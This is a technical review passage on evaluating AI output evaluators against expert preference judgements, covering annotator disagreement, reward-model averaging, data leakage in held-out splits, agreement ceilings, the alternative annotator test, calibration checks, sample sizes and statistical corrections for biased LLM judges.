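This gives s = 83% for the first round and 77% for the second. So the chemists apparently shared most of their preferences, but differed on about a fifth of pairs for reasons that would persist if they answered again. The estimate is imprecise because it relies on few repeated pairs.

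The model's AUC on held-out choices rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to above 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising. On the pilot pairs, which the researchers never used for training, the AUC levelled off at about 0.75 once they had collected 3,000 pairs. After each batch of 1,000, they selected new pairs on which the model was uncertain, so the mix of pairs changed as the dataset grew.

For the main collection, Choung and colleagues showed each pair to only one chemist and treated the panel as a single source of labels. This covered more molecules, but nobody can tell from the main dataset whether the model's remaining errors come from careless votes or personal habits. The dataset also reflects the taste of one company's chemists. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* later used 1,000 of the choices to test whether language models share chemists' preferences.

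*Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports higher accuracy, about 80%, in predicting experts' comparisons. But the researchers derived those comparisons from rankings, which can't contain the contradictions that appear when people judge pairs one at a time.

### How one reward averages two people

When experts have opposed preferences, a single reward may not match any of them. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two simulated annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their pooled choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

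In a milder version, suppose the first annotator scores iced coffee 3, lukewarm 2 and hot −2, and the second annotator's scores are the reverse. Each casts half the votes on every comparison.

| Choice | First annotator | Second annotator | Pooled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm over iced | 27% | 98% | 63% |
| Lukewarm over hot | 98% | 27% | 63% |
| Iced over hot | 99% | 1% | 50% |

The Bradley–Terry fit puts lukewarm coffee about 0.5 above the other two options, although it is nobody's favourite. The fit also reproduces the pooled percentages perfectly, so testing the reward on more pooled votes from the same two people would not reveal this problem.

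A compromise between experts' preferences might be acceptable if everyone had to receive the same answer. It is harder to defend when the experts belong to different schools of thought and an answer that mixes their approaches would be worse than one that follows either.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in text. They trained a model on the combined choices of two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones, and it wrote many medium-length sentences. Their method for separating the two annotators without knowing who had made which choice worked in the coffee example but failed on the sentences.

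### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed about chatbot answers in two datasets. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read a sample of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

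| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
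| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of the causes are differences in taste or interpretation, so more careful reading would not remove them. Length is the top cause in both datasets, and evaluators also pick up on it too easily. The researchers inferred the causes without asking the annotators, and agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of about 0.6).

Ordinary reward models barely reflect these splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when each answer had annotators who strongly preferred it.

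Agreement among experts also depends on the field. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for an evaluator trained on these labels, and its own evaluator reached 65.7%. This limit is too low. If experts split 83 to 17 on every pair, two experts would agree 72% of the time, while an evaluator that always picked the majority choice would match a random expert 83% of the time. The paper's evaluator may therefore have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

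In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) asks whether a different panel would have given different answers. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair in MultiPref, and the two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. Jha then selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

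With only two people in each group, much of this could be chance. If 82% of experts and 82% of the crowd preferred the same answer on every pair, two unanimous groups would pick opposite answers about 9% of the time. All three language models Jha tested as judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, which is better evidence of a real difference. But this could also happen if the crowd's labels were less noisy.

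### Preferences that change

Experts can also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. They did so for 74% of the preferences they had first called strong and 59% of those they had called slight. If every change were a random slip, 68% agreement would imply a flip rate of 20% per judgment, enough to nearly triple the number of votes needed on close pairs. The researchers dropped the slight preferences from their tests, which gives cleaner labels but removes fine distinctions that an evaluator may need to learn.

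In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) do not express a preference at all. Their evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale, not comparisons. They found 44 cases in which someone rated the same chatbot reply twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% of these as showing no real preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In another 32%, the person seemed to form a view on the spot, for example when a neutral reply to a controversial question could seem either balanced or evasive.

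Inconsistent annotators can also change the overall result. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. But the scale may explain part of the effect, because someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

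Repeating questions does not catch every problem. If one expert always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will look consistent. Clearer instructions or interviews are a better way to find this kind of disagreement.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could shift the judgements of a whole group of raters at once. Suppose raters prefer answer A 60% of the time when rested and 45% of the time under strain. If 80% of the votes come from strained raters, A gets 48% of the votes and loses, however many votes the developer collects. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no experimental results.

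### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to include each annotator's identity in the model, so that personal habits do not end up in the common reward. For expert j, the developer could fit

log odds of preferring A = r_A − r_B + h_j(x_A − x_B),

where x is a feature such as length and h_j is expert j's extra liking for it. The values of h_j average zero across the panel. After fitting, the developer keeps r and discards the personal terms. Any habit that the whole panel shares remains in r.

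Estimating an annotator's habits requires enough votes from that person. Choung and colleagues' chemists contributed about 150 each, and even 1,000 pooled votes produced an AUC of only 0.60. So 150 votes would have been far too few to train a separate reward model for each chemist, but they might have been enough to estimate one or two habits per person. The developer also has to store a code identifying the expert with each vote, as Jha recommends.

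Reliability weights give less influence to experts who make more mistakes. On close comparisons, a vote from an expert with a 5% flip rate carries 81% as much information as an error-free vote, compared with 36% at a 20% flip rate. But developers usually estimate reliability from agreement with the rest of the panel, so an expert who often spots errors that colleagues miss will look unreliable and lose influence on the cases where their judgement is most valuable.

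Excluding outliers has the same drawback to a greater degree, and chance can affect who is excluded. Okabe and colleagues applied their 75% threshold to experts with at least 30 comparisons. With exactly 30 comparisons, an expert whose true rate is 80% would fall below that threshold about 24% of the time. It makes sense to review an outlier's disputed votes before removing the person.

Other developers try to model several standards at once. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for simulated robots with four scoring components and a router that sets the weight of each. Its gain over a single reward was negligible with labels from 10 annotators and clear with labels from 100, which is discouraging for a typical expert panel. The weights also depend only on the robot's behaviour, not on who is judging it, so each behaviour still gets one score. If two annotators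 permanently disagree about the same pair, the model cannot represent both views.

A reward model can instead predict both an average score and a spread for each output. Zhang and colleagues found that such models distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones better than standard models did, with an AUC 0.16 higher. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also predicts an average and a spread, and trains on datasets with several labels per comparison. Developers who collect one vote per pair would have to budget for several. Comparisons alone also don't determine the scale of the scores, since doubling every average and every spread gives the same predicted choices.

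Larger panels dilute individual quirks, but experts who share training or working conditions are not fully independent. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten experts count as about five and a hundred as about nine. Recruiting from different institutions and traditions can therefore do more than recruiting many similar people. Testing the evaluator on experts who were not on the panel helps to show whether it has learned more than the panel's own habits.

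### Disagreement as noise and as information

The traditional view is that disagreement between annotators is noise around a correct answer, so developers should average it out. This is reasonable when the question has a correct answer and annotators make independent mistakes. Averaging also keeps the evaluator simple and produces the single score that most systems need.

The opposing view is that disagreement contains information that a single reward discards. For example, a 60/40 split over two treatment plans might be the most useful thing a panel can report. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that pooling judgments determines which acceptable interpretations remain visible to the system. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, attributes disagreement to the material, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't.

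Both views can be right about different votes in the same dataset. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences of degree. If two annotators agree that the preferred answer is good, but one calls the rejected answer "normal" and the other calls it "bad", the method learns from both labels.

Mistakes are often hard to tell from considered minority opinions. Besides repeated pairs, reading behaviour may help distinguish them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read chatbot answers and found that rereading was associated with agreement, and long, looping paths through the text with disagreement. These are only associations, and a looping path could reflect confusion or unusual care.

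When a stable minority of an expert panel rejects the majority's choice, the most direct way to find out why is to have both sides explain their reasons and then let everyone vote again. If the minority has found a factual error, the others will probably change their votes, and the corrected label is more useful than the original average. If both sides still hold their positions, the disagreement is real, and the developer has to decide whether the evaluator should follow one side, report the split or use a different standard for each kind of task.

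## How held-out judgements test calibration

A held-out test measures how well an evaluator handles only the kinds of new cases included in the test. An evaluator that predicts experts' choices on new pairs from familiar tasks may fail on new tasks, and one that works on new tasks may still be imitating the particular experts whose judgements it was trained on. Developers therefore need to decide what they want to claim before they split the data.

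| Claim about the evaluator | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| It predicts more choices on the same tasks | Pairs, with every vote on them |
| It works on new tasks | Whole tasks, with all their outputs |
| It has learned more than this panel's habits | All votes from some experts |
| It will work on the next AI system | All outputs from some models |

### What a random split leaks

A random split of the pairs supports only the first claim. Suppose experts compare all six pairs among four outputs on each of 500 tasks, and the developer sets aside a random fifth of the pairs for testing. The chance that a test pair has no other pair from its task in the training set is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the training set contains "A over B" and "B over C", an evaluator that has memorised those outputs can get "A over C" right without learning anything that applies to other tasks. Every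 expert will also have votes in both the training and test sets.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, shows how large the resulting error can be by correcting an earlier version of the same paper. Kirin trained small classifiers to predict, from a language model's internal states, which of two replies a person had preferred. One classifier had two mirror-image training rows per pair, and the first version of the paper split the data by row. The classifier's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5% after Kirin kept each pair's rows together and fixed an error in truncating long conversations.

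Leakage can also lower a score. Another classifier judged one reply at a time, and for 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set with the opposite label. The classifier tended to give the test reply that same label, so it was right only 22% of the time. A third evaluator scored 95% because the preferred reply always came first in the test. It scored 19% with the order reversed, and 65% when its judgements from the two orders were averaged.

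Kirin recommends counting the pairs that appear on both sides of the split, which should be zero. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) assigns each prompt, problem or company to one side using a hash of its name. A random shuffle, even a repeatable one, can move items between sides when the dataset grows. The paper also treats a suspiciously good result, such as an AUC of 0.86 when an earlier, cleaner estimate was 0.75, as a sign of leakage.

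Most evidence on unseen annotators comes from people who wrote questions rather than people who compared answers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested language models on questions by crowd workers who had written none of the training questions. On OpenBookQA, the models scored 12 to 23 points lower on five groups of unseen writers than on random splits of the same size. On two other datasets, scores on unseen writers were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than on random splits. *DQI* (2020) repeats the earlier paper's advice to use different annotators for training and testing.

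Holding out tasks and experts together leaves many votes unused. If a developer divides both into five equal groups and holds out one of each, 64% of the votes are available for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% involve a held-out task or a held-out expert, but not both, so they can't go in either set. Rotating the groups eventually uses every vote, but a panel of ten experts still provides evidence about only ten people.

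An evaluator's errors can also depend on which model it is judging. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) used Llama-3 70B to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but its marks put the ten best models badly out of order. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can overstate one model's win rate by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Such a judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true win rates differ by more than 30 points. A developer can look for these errors by leaving out one model at a time and comparing the evaluator's win rate for that model with the experts'.

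### How a test set wears out

A test set stops being held out once its results influence the evaluator. Choosing the best of many prompts by their scores on the same labels inflates the chosen prompt's score, and the inflation is greater if the developer uses each result to design the next attempt.

Suppose 100 evaluators choose at random on a test set of 200 pairs. The best will score about 59% by luck. If the developer then reverses every evaluator that scored below 50% and takes the majority vote of all 100, the combined evaluator will score about 71% on the same test set, but it will still be right only half the time on new pairs.

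In theory, for k evaluators chosen in advance and n test cases, the error bound grows with √(log k / n). If each evaluator can depend on earlier scores, the guarantee is exponentially worse in k and becomes worthless once k reaches n, according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a reusable test set that adds noise to its answers. This suits large datasets better than a few hundred expert comparisons, which already give noisy scores.

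In practice, reusing test sets heavily has done less harm than it could in theory. After the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 had been in use for years, researchers built new versions of them. As *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) recounts, models generally scored lower on the new versions, but the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones.

This is only mild reassurance for expert comparisons. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, while an expert test set may have 200 pairs. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) also attributes part of the protection against overfitting to the large number of possible labels, and a comparison has only two. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after use. A developer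 with 600 held-out comparisons could split them into three sets of 200 and test each major version of the evaluator on a new set.

### The human benchmark

An evaluator that agrees with experts 70% of the time might be poor or excellent, depending on how often the experts agree with one another. Suppose each expert independently matches the panel's consensus with probability c on every pair, where the consensus is what most experts in a very large panel would choose. Two experts agree if both match it or both miss it, so

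agreement = c² + (1 − c)².

If two experts agree on 71% of pairs, the rate c at which each agrees with the consensus is (1 + √(2 × 0.71 − 1)) / 2, or 82%. A perfect predictor of the consensus would therefore agree with any one expert on 82% of pairs, well above the 71% agreement between two experts.

The same model converts an evaluator's agreement with single experts into its accuracy on the consensus. If the evaluator matches the consensus with probability a, and an expert does so with probability c, the two agree with probability ac + (1 − a)(1 − c). An evaluator that agrees with single experts 71% of the time therefore matches the consensus as often as an expert does, which is 82% of the time. If it agrees with them only 66% of the time, it matches the consensus about 75% of the time.

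The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that experts always agree on 42% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two experts still agree 71% of the time, but an evaluator can now agree with a single expert at most 71% of the time, because it can do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. Real data lies between these extremes, so 71% agreement between experts implies a ceiling somewhere from 71% to 82%. Collecting several expert votes on some pairs shows how close the data is to the second case, the only one where the ceiling equals inter-rater agreement.

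Papers disagree on whether agreement between annotators limits how well a classifier can perform. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) treats it as an approximate upper bound. *SemClinBr*, which describes a set of annotated clinical notes, quotes an earlier study saying that agreement shows how hard a task is but sets no such bound. A study of medical billing codes, *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, gives a counterexample to the bound. On the test set, one annotator's codes matched those of two colleagues with F1 scores of 76 and 67, but matched an automatic system's codes with a score of 79.

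That annotator matched the majority of the three with a score of 85, but this figure is inflated because the annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. For example, if three experts each match the consensus 82% of the time, each will agree with the panel's majority on 86% of pairs. An equally reliable outside evaluator will agree with it on only 77%, and will wrongly look 9 points worse than the experts.

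A fair benchmark scores the evaluator and an expert against the same other people's judgements. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling on predictability from one and scores the classifier on the other. The paper treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a warning of leakage, a mismatched protocol or an underestimated ceiling, not as superhuman performance.

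### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this kind of comparison into a yes-or-no test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same random sample of items, and the judge labels them too. The test then has five steps:

1. Leave out one expert. On each pair, calculate the share of the remaining experts who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the expert left out.
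2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the expert's, and how often the expert's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the expert's rate minus a margin ε, using a paired t-test. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper. The suggested values are 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
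4. Repeat this for every expert, and adjust the results for the number of tests so that, on average, no more than 5% of the judge's "wins" are false.
5. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half the experts.

Suppose three experts label 100 pairs. With the first expert left out, the judge does better on 12 pairs, the expert does better on 18 and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the judge's rate is 0.82 and the expert's is 0.88, a gap of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.055. With a margin of 0.2, t is (0.06 − 0.2) / 0.055, or about −2.6, and the p-value is about 0.006, so the judge wins even though it did worse than the expert. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23 and the judge doesn't win.

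The margin is therefore the most important choice in the test, and 0.2 is very lenient when experts often disagree. Suppose three equally reliable experts agree with one another 71% of the time. When one is held out, the other two disagree on 29% of pairs, which always count as ties. A judge that flips a coin then has an expected gap of only 0.21. With a margin of 0.2, a judge that matched the consensus 60% of the time would pass if the sample were large enough, although each expert matches it 82% of the time. With a margin of 0.1, the cut-off is about 67%. Calderon and colleagues advise a margin below 0.1 and more items when agreement is low, and they ask researchers always to report it.

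*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* finds that judges that pass usually need fewer than 100 items at a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 at 0.1. A judge that is exactly as reliable as the experts may need more. In the 71% example, the judge needs about 50 pairs at a margin of 0.2, and 210 at 0.1, to have an 80% chance of beating a given expert.

The test also assumes that the items are independent and that the annotators are qualified, since a judge can pass by outperforming careless annotators. Failing the test does not prove that a judge is bad. None of the six models Calderon and colleagues tried passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared two conversations, but each expert had judged only about 82 items and could usually be compared with only one other expert.

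Many preference datasets have too few shared items to use the test. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators judged only ten pairs each, too few for the individual t-tests to be informative. The researchers reported only how often the automated judge did at least as well as the annotator left out. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a more suitable design, in which three graduate students each compared the same 50 pairs of descriptions without knowing which method had produced them.

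*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for shared annotators. This version needs at least three votes per item but not the voters' identities. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human votes on each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance. It then replaces one of the three votes with the judge's and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. If alpha is 0.42 among the humans, a 10% increase in disagreement lowers it to about 0.36.

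This margin is stricter for noisy panels. In the 71% example, a judge must match the consensus at least 76% of the time to pass, however large the sample. In simulations with four possible labels, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were better than the humans when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the judges that were worse. The test needs more items when verdicts are binary.

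On real data, 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations passed, and in 49 of those the judge raised agreement above the human level. One dataset of small photographs had known correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1. Alpha is below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. A judge can also pass by agreeing with the larger of two groups of experts, so a developer who wants both groups represented has to test the judge against each one separately.

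### Checking probabilities

A developer tests probability calibration by comparing the evaluator's probabilities with experts' choices. A reliability diagram groups pairs into bins by the probability the evaluator assigned to one output being preferred, then plots each bin's average probability against the share of its pairs in which experts preferred that output. For a well-calibrated evaluator, the points lie close to the diagonal.

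*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used 490 pairs to test two ways of getting probabilities from a judge. The first asked the judge to state the probability that answer A was better, and the second used the probabilities the judge assigned to the words of its verdict.

| Range | Stated by the judge: average | A won | From the verdict's words: average | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
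| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The stated probabilities were off by an average of 12 points across the bins, and the probabilities taken from the words by 27. If the 490 pairs were spread evenly across the bins, each win rate would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. In that case, noise could easily explain the 5-point gap in the lowest bin of stated probabilities, but not the 23-point gap between 69% and 46%.

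Histogram binning uses the same table to correct the evaluator. It replaces every probability in a bin with that bin's observed win rate, so a stated 69% becomes 46%. Here, pairs from the 60–80% bin would get a lower probability than pairs from the 40–60% bin, which would get 53%. This reversal is probably noise, and the developer can remove it by merging neighbouring bins until the win rates rise from each bin to the next. The developer has to test the corrected probabilities on other labels, because they automatically match the win rates in the labels used to fit them.

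How a developer builds the bins also matters. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of pairs, which avoids nearly empty ones, and leaves out pairs the human called a tie. Even with equal bins, a small test makes a well-calibrated evaluator look worse than it is. With 200 pairs in ten equal bins and probabilities around 75%, a perfectly calibrated evaluator would have an expected calibration error of about 0.08 from chance alone. Estimating the win rate in one bin to within 5 points takes about 320 judgements, or 3,200 for ten bins. Li therefore relies mainly on the Brier score and the log loss, which need no bins.

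If one expert judged a pair once, none of these checks can show whether 60% was the right probability for that pair, because either choice is compatible with 60%. Pooling many such pairs helps only partly. Suppose an evaluator assigns its predicted output a 60% chance of being preferred on each of 100 pairs, and experts choose that output on 60 of them. If more experts judged each pair, they might split 60/40 on every one, or they might unanimously choose the predicted output on 60 pairs and unanimously reject it on 40. The evaluator's probabilities are exactly right in the first case and badly wrong in the second, but one vote per pair could give the same result in both.

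A second expert's vote on each pair distinguishes the two cases, because two experts would agree on 52% of pairs in the first case and on all of them in the second. Checking a single pair takes far more votes. If six of ten experts choose A, the 95% interval for the true share of experts who prefer A runs from 31% to 83%, and narrowing it to 10 points either way takes about 90 votes.

Developers also have to test an evaluator's probabilities against the right kind of label. Li and colleagues define the probability as the share of annotators who would prefer an output. Testing such a probability against majority verdicts will make an accurate evaluator look underconfident, because the verdict is the same whether 60% or 90% of annotators prefer the output. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) instead tests against a label drawn at random from the annotators' votes.

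Careless votes can have the opposite effect. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that an annotator sometimes chooses at random instead of reading. If that happens on a fifth of the votes, a true 90/10 preference appears as 82/18, and an evaluator that correctly predicts 90% looks overconfident.

In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) collected ten votes on each of 24 pairs of charts and compared the spread of the votes with the spread of repeated verdicts from five models. The voters were volunteers used to reading charts, not design experts. Because ten votes are noisy, the researchers first simulated a perfectly calibrated model, which was more certain than the voters on 11 pairs on average and rarely on more than 15. Four of the five real models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.5, were more certain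 than the voters on 21 to 24 pairs.

The fifth, Phi-4, came close to the simulated model, but it misidentified or failed to name the type of chart in 57% of its responses, so its verdicts probably varied because it misread the charts rather than because it could tell where people disagree. The study measures how much verdicts vary between runs, so these models might do better if asked to state a probability.

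### How many judgements a test needs

If an evaluator agrees with experts on 70% of 200 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate extends about 6 points either way. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

| Pairs | Margin if independent | Margin with five related pairs per task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 points | ±17.0 points |
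| 100 | ±9.0 | ±12.1 |
| 200 | ±6.4 | ±8.5 |
| 500 | ±4.0 | ±5.4 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±3.8 |

The last column allows for clustering. If an evaluator misunderstands a task, it will probably get several of that task's pairs wrong, so those pairs provide less information than the same number from different tasks. As with experts who share errors, m pairs per task whose results have a correlation of ρ raise the number of pairs needed by a factor of

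1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five pairs per task and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. Adding pairs to the same tasks soon stops helping. At that correlation, 40 tasks can't provide more information than 200 independent pairs, however many comparisons the experts make per task.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, gives an extreme example of reusing responses. He formed 111,400 pairs from 480 scored responses, and a cheap judge's preference matched a stronger model's on 73.6% of the pairs it did not tie. Treating these pairs as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval, a fraction of a percentage point wide, so Sood reports the figure only as a description. A cleaner comparison used 49 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt. The judge tied on 23 and was right on 84.6% of the other 26, with an interval from 66.5% to 93.8%. A developer can account for clustering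 in the data by resampling whole tasks instead of individual pairs when computing the interval.

Comparing two agreement rates takes many more judgements than estimating one. A developer needs about 1,350 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of telling 66% from 71% at the usual 5% significance level. The clustering described above raises that to about 2,430. A 200-pair test therefore can't show that an evaluator at 66% falls short of experts who agree 71% of the time.

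Comparing two evaluators takes far fewer pairs when both judge the same ones, because only the pairs on which they choose differently affect the comparison. If they choose differently on 15% of pairs, about 470 independent pairs are enough to detect a 5-point difference.

Choosing the pairs well can also make it possible to measure a judge's agreement with people more precisely. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derive a bound on how many human annotations this measurement takes. They report that better ways of selecting items improved its precision by up to 41% over random selection.

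### Correcting a biased judge with expert labels

A judge that fails these tests can still help estimate how often one system beats another if experts label some of the pairs. One method uses the judge's error rates to correct its results. Suppose the judge picks the new system on 85% of the pairs where experts prefer it, and on 25% of the pairs where experts prefer the old one. If the new system's true win rate is w, the judge will pick it on a fraction 0.25 + 0.60w of all pairs. If the judge picks the new system on 60% of pairs, the true win rate is about 58%.

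*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares this method with using the same expert labels for a direct estimate. The correction helps most when the true rate is near 50%, and it helps in more situations as the judge becomes more accurate. The judge's error rates have to be measured on the systems being compared, since a judge can be more lenient towards one model than another.

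Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a design that works even if the judge's errors follow no simple pattern. The judge evaluates all N pairs, and experts label a random subset. The estimated win rate is the average over all pairs of

m + (d / π) × (y − m).

Here m is the expert verdict predicted from the judge's output, and y is the actual verdict, 1 if the new system wins and 0 if it loses. The indicator d is 1 if an expert labelled the pair and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the pair was selected for labelling.

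Suppose the judge predicts an average win rate of 60% for the new system over 2,000 pairs, and experts label a random 100 of them. On those 100, the judge's predictions average 62%, but experts prefer the new system only 55% of the time. The judge overestimates by 7 points, so the corrected win rate is 53%.

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The developer sets the selection probabilities, so the estimate stays valid however bad the judge is, though a worse judge makes it less precise. The labelled pairs must be a random sample with known probabilities, so experts can't choose the cases that interest them. The method corrects only the average and leaves each individual verdict as unreliable as before, so it doesn't improve best-of-N selection or training.

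Kim derives how many labels the design needs. Let n* be the number of expert labels that would be enough without a judge, and R² the share of the variation in expert verdicts that the judge predicts. The selection probability then has to satisfy

N / n* = 1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π) / π.

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and 2,000 judged pairs, π is about 3% and experts need to label 65 pairs. With 400 judged pairs, they need to label 93. However many judged pairs there are, experts need to label at least n*(1 − R²) pairs, which is 60 here.

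Experts should label more of the pairs where the judge predicts their preferences poorly. In Kim's example, the judge's predictions have an R² of 0.8 on half of 1,000 items and 0.3 on the other half. The best plan has experts label 33 items from the better-predicted half and 61 from the other, 94 in total. By the same formula, labelling both halves at the same rate would take 101. Kim finds that varying the rate reduces labelling by up to 13% when the judge's reliability varies greatly, but by only about 2% when it varies moderately.

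An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for pairwise verdicts. If each system wins half the time and the judge errs equally in both directions, R² is (2 × agreement − 1)².

| Judge's agreement with experts | R² | Fewest labels that match 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 168 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 128 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 102 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 72 |

A judge with 70% agreement therefore saves at most 16% of the labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests several corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena. For each pair of models, it uses a random 10% of about 400 to 500 votes as labels, which gives fewer than 50. Even if the judge helped as much as doubling the number of labels, a win rate near 50% would have a 95% interval of about 10 points either way.

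### The limit on what correction can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that no unbiased correction of yes-or-no scores can increase the effective number of expert labels by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − R²), unless it also uses information about the individual prompts. They also prove that R² is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In that case, correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

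High agreement doesn't show that a judge is useful. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that called every answer correct would agree with the truth 90% of the time but provide no information. A judge that caught all 100 errors but also rejected 100 correct answers would have the same 90% agreement. Half of its rejections would be wrong, but it would still be useful. The R² between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so each expert label becomes worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

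The limit held in experiments. With GPT-4 as the judge and experts' choices on MT-Bench as the truth, the best possible gain was below a factor of two for all six models. On MMLU the gain was often much lower, and with yes-or-no verdicts it exceeded two only when a leading model judged the far weaker Llama-2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the gains, and the gain slightly exceeded two in one more case, where the model was about 5 points less accurate than its judge.

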